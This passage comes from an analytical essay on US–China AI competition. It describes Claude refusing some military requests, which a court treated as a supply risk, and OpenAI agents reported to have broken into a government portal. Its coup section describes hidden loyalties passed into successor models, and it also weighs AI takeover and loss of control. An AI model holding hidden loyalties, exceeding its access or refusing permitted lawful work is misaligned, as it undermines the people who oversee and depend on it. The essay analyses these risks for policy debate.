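On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei and gave him until 27 February to accept. He threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first would treat the company as essential to national security and the second would treat it as a danger. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

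The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the American military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The department issued its formal decision on 3 March, under two laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

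### What the courts decided

Because the government had relied on two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in her case is meant for sabotage by hostile foreign actors, and she found that Anthropic's negotiating position was nothing like that. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026), her other main findings were that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, that it had given the company no notice or chance to respond, and that Hegseth's ban on all business with the company had no basis in any statute, which the government conceded.

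Lin also doubted that the department believed its own explanation, because officials had continued to discuss using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. They were unlikely to do that if they expected the company to sabotage its software. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her as writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She left the department free to choose another supplier.

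On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the department under the second law, by two votes to one. This law covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of a technology, so the department did not have to show bad intent. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the majority was persuaded by the worry that commanders couldn't be certain Claude would do a lawful task when they needed it. Claude had refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting its terms, not for the company's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

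On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Unless a higher court changes them, the two rulings together let the department keep Claude out of its own systems but do not let it cut Anthropic off from every military contractor's other business.

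Supporters and critics of Premise 5 can both cite this case. A company defied the secretary of war, sued him, won substantial relief in court and went on operating. But if Lin is right, the government also tried to cripple it for criticising the government over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Neither court was asked whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and neither ruling stops it from doing so. The department can buy from a supplier that accepts its terms, so one company's refusal protects the public only if no rival has a model good enough for the job. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protects only Americans.

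### Promises and a guardrail

In mid-September 2026, Trump rejected new guardrails for AI. Axios reported his view that the only one it needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Even people who think Trump fits that description should worry, because the next president might not, and a president's own character is a weak limit on what that president does.

Two weeks later he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. The accord is some evidence of restraint, since outside auditors may find problems a company would prefer to hide. It is weak evidence for Premise 5, though, because the commitments reported in the press concern how companies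 build AI, not how the government uses it.

### How AI could replace the people who refuse

In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that powerful AI could let one person or a small group seize control of an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to try. They point out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants today. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs them too.

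South Korea showed how much it can matter that soldiers are able to refuse orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag the lawmakers out. The soldiers didn't, and within three hours of the declaration 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later. The commanders in Seoul had much the same choice as the officers in Leipzig in 1989. If Yoon had commanded machines that obeyed only him, they could have emptied the chamber before the vote.

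The first way to remove that choice is to build AI that is openly loyal to one person. A president might order that military or government systems put his instructions above everyone else's, and justify this as keeping the chain of command clear. The same could happen gradually in the civil service. Nord and colleagues cite estimates that more than 300,000 federal employees left the government in 2025. Losing so many people would normally make it harder for a president to carry out his plans, but if AI could do their jobs, he could replace them with systems that wouldn't object, leak or resign.

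A hidden loyalty is harder to guard against. A system might appear to follow the law while secretly serving whoever trained it. An executive at an AI company could have AI systems insert the loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on to theirs, until one of these later systems ran part of the army. Very few people would need to know. If each person who knew about a plot had an independent 2% chance of exposing it, a plot involving 200 people would stay secret less than 2% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018), while one involving five people would stay secret about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). Real conspirators influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how AI can make a plot easier to hide by doing the work of the other 195 people.

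The third risk is exclusive access, which can arise without anyone planning it. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for the good reason that criminals could use it to break into computers. If a much stronger model were released under similar restrictions, a few executives or officials might alone have access to a system that could plan a campaign, design weapons and find flaws in the army's software. Anyone who might resist them would have only weaker systems.

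These mechanisms can operate without a foreign enemy, and a lead over China would not help prevent them. A longer lead might make exclusive access more dangerous, because nobody outside the leading project would have a comparable system to defend themselves with.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build AI that refuses to help with a coup, and to check it for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the strongest systems. Their first proposal is in tension with the Anthropic case, where the appeals court accepted that a model that might refuse orders is a security risk. An army does need equipment that works, and a model that won't summarize an intercepted message because it mentions violence is a problem for an analyst. But soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a military AI that would carry out any order would lack that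 protection. Developers would need to build systems that reliably perform lawful tasks and refuse unlawful ones, and they would need someone other than the commander to decide which is which.

### The proponents' reply

A proponent can accept all of this and still defend Premise 5, because the premise is only that a democratic winner would be better than an autocratic one. The Chinese government does not need an AI-enabled coup, because it already has the power that an American plotter would have to seize. The outcome that critics describe as the worst for America is therefore roughly where China would start.

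The way each country treats a defiant company supports this reply. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the regulators had stopped his company Ant Group from selling shares in what would have been the largest flotation in history, and he was absent from public view for about three months. No Chinese judge called the regulators' action illegal and baseless. China's intelligence law also requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese laboratory would have no legal basis for refusing to let the security ministry use its model for surveillance. In the United States, Anthropic got its first court order less than a month after Trump's announcement. Trade associations and people who work in AI filed their own arguments with the court, newspapers covered the case throughout, and Amodei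 continued to publish essays on what the government should do.

Democracies also recover. According to Nord and colleagues, countries have reversed about 70% of the slides towards autocracy in the current worldwide wave, and elections were often the turning point. South Korea's score rose significantly in the year after Yoon's attempt, and Poland and Brazil have recovered much of what they lost. An index that fell 0.18 in a year under one president could rise again under another. Citizens of an autocracy have no equivalent way to change their government's direction, and if the regime had powerful AI, they might never get one.

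The main proponents themselves see risks in how democracies might use AI. Amodei wants legal limits on democracies' use of AI at home, and his list of dangerous actors includes both democracies and AI companies. He writes that these companies control large data centres, know the most about how to use their models, and reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. Amodei therefore agrees with critics who fear American misuse of AI, and his company's conduct towards the Department of War matched what he had written.

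This is a strong reply, but its best evidence comes from a period when government still needs people. The March court order worked because officials obeyed it. According to Nord and colleagues, slides towards autocracy usually reverse around the end of the first electoral cycle, or about four years in the United States. If AI developed as fast as the strong version of Premise 2 requires, a president or an executive could gain a decisive advantage at home much sooner. Proponents of the strong version are therefore relying on corrections that might come too late. The weak version has less of a problem, because slower progress leaves time for elections and lawsuits.

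### How large a difference the evidence supports

At present the difference is large for people who live in the two countries. The gap between their scores on V-Dem's index fell by a quarter, from about 0.71 in 2024 to 0.53 in 2025. The index measures institutions and can't predict what a government would do with unlimited power. But an American can still sue, publish or vote against the president, and that is how anyone would limit his use of AI.

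Premise 5 depends on how differently democratic and autocratic winners would behave after winning. Let *q* be the probability that a democratic winner stays answerable to its voters while it acquires powerful AI, and *r* the probability that an autocratic winner becomes answerable to its people. If an unaccountable ruler with such AI is equally bad whichever country he comes from, the benefit of a democratic victory is the increase in the chance of an accountable winner, *q* − *r*. With *r* at 5%, that increase is 85 percentage points if *q* is 90%, but only 45 if *q* is 50%.

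Nobody has measured *q*. It is surely higher than *r*, since keeping working courts and elections is easier than creating them under a regime that could watch everyone. But the weakening of Congress and the treatment of Anthropic are reasons to put *q* lower than most people would have a few years ago. The mechanisms described in *AI-enabled coups* are a reason not to put it near 100% for any country. *q* would be highest if Congress and the courts could see and limit how the government used its AI systems, and much lower if one office or one company had the only copy.

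Even a high *q* gives less assurance to people outside the United States, because the winner would answer only to American voters. The difference for them is probably still positive, and an alliance that shared control would increase it, but it depends more on the mixed American record abroad than on American law.

The same arithmetic bears on what proponents should prioritize. If *p* is the probability that a democracy wins, the overall chance of an accountable winner is *pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*. Suppose *p* is 80%, *q* is 60% and *r* is 5%. Raising *p* by ten percentage points adds 5.5 points to the overall chance, while raising *q* by ten adds 8. The measurements of chips and models suggest that *p* is already fairly high, so a law that limits what the US government may do with AI could raise the overall chance more than several extra months of lead would.

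## Statements and simulations on mutual fear between the US and China

The AI lead that proponents want for democracies looks like a threat to Chinese leaders. They can accept that one country may get powerful AI first and gain a decisive advantage, and conclude that China must either win or stop the United States from winning. If both governments reason this way, the lock-in argument could help cause the race it describes, and perhaps a war.

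### The argument with the names exchanged

Most of the argument still works if the United States and China switch places. A Chinese strategist could write that the United States may well be first, and would have better evidence for this than Americans have for Premise 1, because American models and chips are ahead. The strategist could add that Washington already imposes terms abroad, since it decides which chips Chinese companies may buy and has pressed Malaysia to stop others from passing them on. The strategist could also claim that China would use the same power more gently, because its officials have said for decades that it will never seek hegemony.

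Premise 3 changes the most. American proponents fear that the Communist Party's rule would become permanent, while the Party fears losing power. Some of the proponents' proposals give the Party reason for this fear. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Communist Party lost power that year, and Chinese officials study its fall as a warning. Corr proposes using AI to break Chinese censorship.

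The American version is more convincing. American courts and elections still restrain the government in ways that Chinese ones don't, and many Chinese people might be glad to see the Party fall. But the Party commands China's army and nuclear weapons, so its fears affect what China does whether or not they are justified.

### Jervis's security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how two states can frighten each other without either wanting a war. Sometimes the steps one state takes to make itself safer make the other less safe. The other responds by arming, the first sees this as hostile, and both can end up less secure than before.

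Jervis argued that the dilemma is worse when attack has the advantage over defence. He suggested judging this by asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack, and whether it does better to strike first or to wait. He argued that the dilemma is also worse when offensive and defensive preparations look alike, because a state then can't protect itself without seeming to threaten its neighbours.

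| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | The most dangerous case: each state has reason to arm quickly and expect the worst | A dilemma remains, but states can protect themselves without threatening each other much |
| **Preparations look different** | States can recognise an aggressor, but aggression may pay | The safest case |

Whether AI favours attack depends on the weapon. Hiding submarines and mobile missiles is probably still easier than finding them, which favours the defender. In cyberspace an attacker needs only one flaw and the defender has to fix them all, but a defender with early access to the best model can fix many before anyone uses them. If Premise 2 is right and the first country to build powerful AI can override everyone else, moving first beats any amount of defence. A government that believes this will think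 it is in the left-hand column even if no existing weapon favours attack.

The evidence that offensive and defensive AI look alike is stronger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers published by RAND, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about a good deal but broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AI badly. Two contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explain that nuclear programmes have visible facilities with few other uses, whereas civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

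An AI model that one country sees as a defence can look like a threat to another. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called Chinese models dangerous and said that the best defence was for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier". Two months earlier Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, had written about largely the same American systems. KPBS quotes his conclusion that the current capabilities of technology from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI pose "serious risks to my country's critical information infrastructure".

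To address this resemblance, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or specific safety protocols. Companies would have a commercial reason to join because governments could pay more for compliant systems and shut other suppliers out of valuable markets. The cartel could reassure each side about drones and command systems, but it would help less with a civilian model that can find a way into a power grid, because the model could be used for that without being relabelled.

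### What Chinese officials said

In his September essay, Amodei called for an AI slowdown and continued chip restrictions on China, and Beijing responded mostly to the second request. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that "confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. The Commerce Ministry was harsher, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

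The Commerce Ministry treated one executive's essay as American policy, but on the day its remarks appeared, President Trump called the pressure for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The ministry was partly right, though, because the chip restrictions that Amodei defends are American policy.

The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objected that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

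Xiang's objection is the most serious. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raises a similar one, asking what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to chips. A proponent can answer that a rival with little chance of winning has more reason to make a deal. That may be true, but the rival also has more reason to suspect that the deal is meant to keep it behind.

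*China Daily*, the Party's main English-language newspaper, attributed commercial motives to Amodei and the American executives who backed him. It said they wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. It also said that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", and that treating AI as a zero-sum race makes it harder to cooperate on risks neither country can manage alone.

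### What Chinese insiders may believe

Official statements like these serve the interests of those who make them. Beijing wants the chip controls lifted, and appeals to openness suit a country whose companies compete by giving models away. Chen wrote his essay for a Chinese audience, but a security minister also benefits when people believe in a large foreign threat. He warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could endanger China's "political, institutional, and ideological security". That warning fits what is known of the Party's priorities, but it doesn't show that he expects the United States to gain a decisive advantage.

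Documents written for Party officials are probably a better guide to what the leadership takes seriously. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in mid-November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the journal didn't call for a slowdown and may not have been announcing a change in policy.

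Chinese developers discuss recursive self-improvement openly. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the underlying concept "a very plain idea". Yet jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect human-level AI but not superintelligence. If so, they are working on the process Amodei fears most without believing it will decide who rules the world. All of these people were speaking in public, where they have to consider investors and officials. Outsiders can only guess what Xi Jinping privately expects from powerful AI.

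These beliefs affect how dangerous the rivalry is. A government that sees AI mainly as a tool for factories and hospitals has little reason to attack a data centre. It would have more reason if it came to share the American belief that AI can provide a decisive advantage.

### What American officials say

Trump put that belief simply on 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, when he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". SI, or super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI. His remark resembles the one by Putin that Altman quoted in 2024, that the leader in AI would rule the world, though Trump didn't say what the winner would gain. Bessent said that the United States was ahead in the race and "must stay ahead".

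Other officials have tried to sound less threatening. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" or regime change there, but he insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Chinese planners might believe him and still worry, because a future president could have different aims and would inherit the same AI.

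Each country's military is also giving the other reasons to worry. In September Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says China's army has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries.

### When fear is a reason to attack

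A state that fears permanent subordination to a rival may prefer to fight now. If its leaders think this outcome has probability *p* and would be a loss of *V*, they have a reason to attack or sabotage the rival when *pV* exceeds *C*, the loss from the resulting conflict.

Suppose *V* is 100 and *C* is 20. If the leaders put *p* at 10%, their expected loss is 10 and they wait. If they put it at 30%, their expected loss is 30 and they have a reason to attack, provided the attack would remove the danger completely. If it only halved the danger, to 15%, it would reduce the expected loss by 15 but cause a loss of 20. Covert sabotage might still be worthwhile. If it caused a loss of 3 and lowered *p* by ten percentage points, it would reduce the expected loss by 10, so it would be worth doing unless the chance of starting the full conflict was above 35% (3 + 0.35 × 20 = 10).

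A war between nuclear powers would probably mean a loss of far more than 20 on this scale. Nuclear deterrence will probably survive powerful AI, and if it does, permanent subordination is also less likely. Both are good reasons to doubt that either country would bomb the other's data centres.

In principle, the two sides should be able to find a bargain that both prefer to war. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that bargaining can fail when power is shifting, because the rising state can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Aschenbrenner's offer to leave China's internal affairs alone has this weakness, because nothing would force the United States to keep the promise once it had a decisive advantage.

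Fearon now argues in the RAND collection that AI won't end the mutual vulnerability that nuclear weapons created. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if the strike were technically impossible.

The historical record on preventive attacks is mixed. American officials considered destroying China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 and sounded out Moscow about it, but they didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Neither China nor Iraq had nuclear weapons at the time. China now has hundreds, so an attack on its AI projects would be much more dangerous.

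The Cairo Review suggests that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might take action against Taiwan that they wouldn't otherwise have considered. TSMC makes the most advanced chips there. Acting against Taiwan would be a poor way to stop a project only months from success, because the chips it needed would already be in American data centres. It would make more sense if Beijing expected the race to last many years.

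Fear can also make a government reckless with its own AI. An article for the Lowy Institute describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. Each then has a reason to launch an unfinished system. Amodei similarly warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The Lowy Institute article assumes that the winner gains almost everything and that losing is fatal. If coming second is harmful but survivable, governments have much less reason to accept such risks.

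It isn't clear whether a faster race would ease or worsen these fears. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks speed itself is the problem because it encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency as well as speed, but a country that thought it was about to win would have little reason to show its rival how close it was.

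### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of preventive attack can create stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They describe a system of "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence. Because every state expects sabotage, none makes the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already roughly in this situation.

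Sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on its rival's project, and might then use insiders or hackers to secretly degrade a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make these steps clear in advance, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections to reduce false alarms. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, partly because China would notice it and respond.

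An advantage of MAIM is that it doesn't depend on trust. It also contradicts Premise 2, because a lead isn't decisive if the rival can sabotage it. But a state would have to know when to act, a problem Jason Ross Arnold raises in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A government may not be able to see a better algorithm the way it can see a missile launch, so it could miss the project that mattered or attack one that posed no threat.

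Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first because of what its rival might do later. This is the same preventive reasoning that makes the race dangerous. A limited attack may also achieve little, because engineers can copy algorithms and model weights to other sites, and a company that loses one data centre may have several more.

Mueller's suggestions for averting attacks, which include hardening AI facilities, concealing them and making them more resilient, work against MAIM. Laboratories need some of the same protections against theft, but each improvement makes sabotage harder and so weakens the threat that is supposed to restrain the laboratories. Mueller also points out that a state may be unable to tell who carried out a covert attack, which makes such attacks hard to deter by threatening retaliation.

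Geography makes the threat of sabotage uneven. Chinese companies train models on rented chips in Norway and Malaysia, so an American strike on a Chinese project could hit an ally. The United States could much more easily cut off access to the chips. China can restrict exports of rare earths and other minerals, as it did in 2025, but that wouldn't stop a training run already under way. Because American laboratories are ahead, the threat of sabotage would mainly restrain the United States. People who want democracies to win would have to accept that China could prevent it.

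Defenders of MAIM can reply that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear red lines. A government might hold back if it saw a fair chance of losing a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Spies might also notice an attempt at full recursive self-improvement because it would use so much compute. These replies make the threat more credible without reducing the risk of a mistaken attack.

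Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, VOA reports. If he is right, China and the United States both have reason to stop any such project, including their own.

### What players do in simulations

Since nobody has seen two countries in the final stage of a race to powerful AI, researchers have asked people to simulate it. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies and decide what to research, what to deploy and whether to cooperate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. It reports that races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international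 cooperation. Players repeatedly made international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Weak cybersecurity and unexpected crises also often changed the course of a game.

The findings are patterns that facilitators noticed across 43 games, which were not independent experiments. The researchers had no comparison group playing under different assumptions about what AI can do. The game's designers built in the possibility of radically transformative AI, so players had a reason to race from the start, and they risked nothing in real life. The games are useful for finding ways an agreement might fail, but not for estimating how likely real governments are to make one.

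*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame on a narrower problem, a confrontation in Asia involving the United States, its allies and China, in which the players had autonomous weapons. The speed of these weapons led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons to signal resolve. This was a single game about military autonomy, so it is weak evidence of how likely such escalation is or how states would behave near superintelligence. It does give a concrete reason to keep people involved in military decisions.

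Written scenarios also depend on the assumptions behind them. *AI 2027*, a fictional account of a race to superintelligence, includes stand-ins for OpenAI and DeepSeek. The Cairo Review agrees with the writer Jack Wiseman that the scenario assumes leaders will be "extremely cavalier" about the strategic balance, but suggests that a mistaken belief that the other side is ahead could matter more.

### Whether China would compete anyway

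Proponents can reply that China would compete whatever Americans said or did. In 2017, five years before the first broad American controls on AI chips, the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Chinese experts haven't embraced Amodei's proposed slowdown. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, told a Hong Kong forum that "Development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a state-backed AI strategy institute, said evidence and market forces should set the pace.

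This is good evidence that China would develop AI anyway, but weaker evidence that it would still race to superintelligence or prepare to sabotage American laboratories. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which are similar to the systems Amodei worries about.

Beijing seems to react to American policy on chips, since it would rather have its companies go without H200s than depend on Washington. Bessent said orders were still few in November, although he thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

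On the other hand, two years after the American commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AI, China has no known equivalent. Beijing may not have taken the recommendation seriously, may be hiding its response, or may be harder to provoke than critics of the race argument fear.

Beijing can give the same reply, because American companies compete with one another for customers and investors and would be unlikely to stop if China did. Each government can therefore truthfully say that its own restraint wouldn't end the competition. But the two governments might still take fewer risks if each could see the other doing so.

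### The Trump–Xi dialogue

The two governments have made some progress towards finding out. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

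According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said before the November summit in Shenzhen that the two sides wanted to use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and alert each other directly to serious incidents. He added that neither side should have illusions about their differences. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

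After the meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions preventing risks and keeping AI under human control, but no specific limits on military systems, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

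Trump's position is unclear. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, and the next day he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails".

In early December the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Kanchwala, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng didn't appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Gong has suggested that, as a next step, the two sides agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

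Such a channel could be valuable even if the governments agreed on nothing else. OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government portal, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. If similar agents got into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have to guess whether Washington had sent them, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. Chinese officials would have to believe the explanation, which is more likely if the two sides have already used the channel for smaller incidents.

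Military contacts are further along. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between the two militaries. The Korea Times reports that a memorandum on preventing accidents is still unfinished, partly because of disagreements within the American administration. Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in December.

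## Race models and the weighing of lock-in against misalignment and war

If the United States developed AI as fast as it could, China would probably be less likely to build powerful AI first. But American companies would also be more likely to lose control of their own systems, and Beijing's fear of losing could lead to war. People arguing about racing tend to stress one of these effects and say little about the others. Comparing them requires a common scale, even a crude one.

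### The balance

The benefit of racing is the product of four numbers:

benefit = (fall in the chance that an autocracy is first) × (chance that being first is decisive) × (chance that an autocratic winner locks in a bad order − chance that a democratic winner does) × (loss from lock-in)

The cost is a sum:

cost = (added misalignment risk × loss from misalignment) + (added war risk × loss from war)

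Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the numbers are only illustrative. Suppose racing makes an autocracy 20 percentage points less likely to be first, and being first has a 40% chance of being decisive. Suppose also that an autocratic winner would have a 70% chance of locking in a bad order, and a democratic winner a 20% chance. Racing then lowers the probability of lock-in by 0.20 × 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.04. If all the losses are equal, racing is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of catastrophe by less than four percentage points, which is the break-even risk.

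| Change to the illustration | Break-even risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Democratic winner locks in a bad order with a probability of 40% | 2.4 |
| Lock-in is half as bad as extinction | 2 |
| Both of these | 1.2 |
| Being first has a 10% chance of being decisive | 1 |
| Being first has a 90% chance of being decisive | 9 |
| Racing makes an autocracy only 5 points less likely to be first | 1 |
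| Racing provokes China and makes it 5 points more likely to be first | Below zero |

Because the factors multiply, halving any of them halves the benefit. The result therefore depends most on the factors people disagree about most. Aschenbrenner would presumably put the chance that being first is decisive near the top of the range and Jeffrey Ding near the bottom, which would change the benefit by a factor of nine or more. The effect of racing on who is first varies less, but it can be negative, in which case racing has no benefit to weigh against its harms.

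The illustration's 20-point gain favors racing. If a democracy already had an 80% chance of being first without racing, a 20-point gain would mean racing removed the danger completely. The 70% also favors racing, because it should exclude any repression that Beijing could automate from second place.

How bad lock-in is compared with extinction is partly a moral question. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the possibility that the first atomic test would vaporise the earth's atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Someone who agrees would set the loss from lock-in well below the loss from extinction, but someone who thinks a permanent totalitarian world would be worse than none would set it above the loss from extinction.

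Compton's colleagues ran the Trinity test in July 1945. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on races for risky technologies, recounts that in 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His calculations turned out to be wrong, but physicists still worried about the danger in 1945. Fear of a German bomb was part of the reason for accepting such risks, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

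War needs its own weight because a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave most of humanity alive. If such a war counted a fifth as much as extinction, adding five points of war risk would use up one of the four points in the illustration.

### Lock-in needs humans in control

An AI that doesn't obey can't help a dictator lock in his rule or a democracy protect anyone, so the benefit of racing has to be multiplied by the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI. At an 80% chance, the four points become 3.2, and at 50% they become 2. A high risk of misalignment therefore both raises the expected harm from racing and lowers the expected benefit.

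Conversely, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, learning that an AI takeover is unrealistic could make catastrophic misuse by people more likely. Optimists about alignment therefore have more reason than pessimists to fear a permanent dictatorship. The case for racing is strongest if AI is easy to control and also gives the winner a decisive advantage, but whether both can be true at once is one of the main disputes.

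The added misalignment risk also has to be a net figure, because the Chinese project could escape control too if the United States held back and China went ahead. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which this matters and racing is rational for a state that cares above all about its own survival. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. It prefers the 10% risk because it regards a Chinese victory as equally bad whether or not China keeps control.

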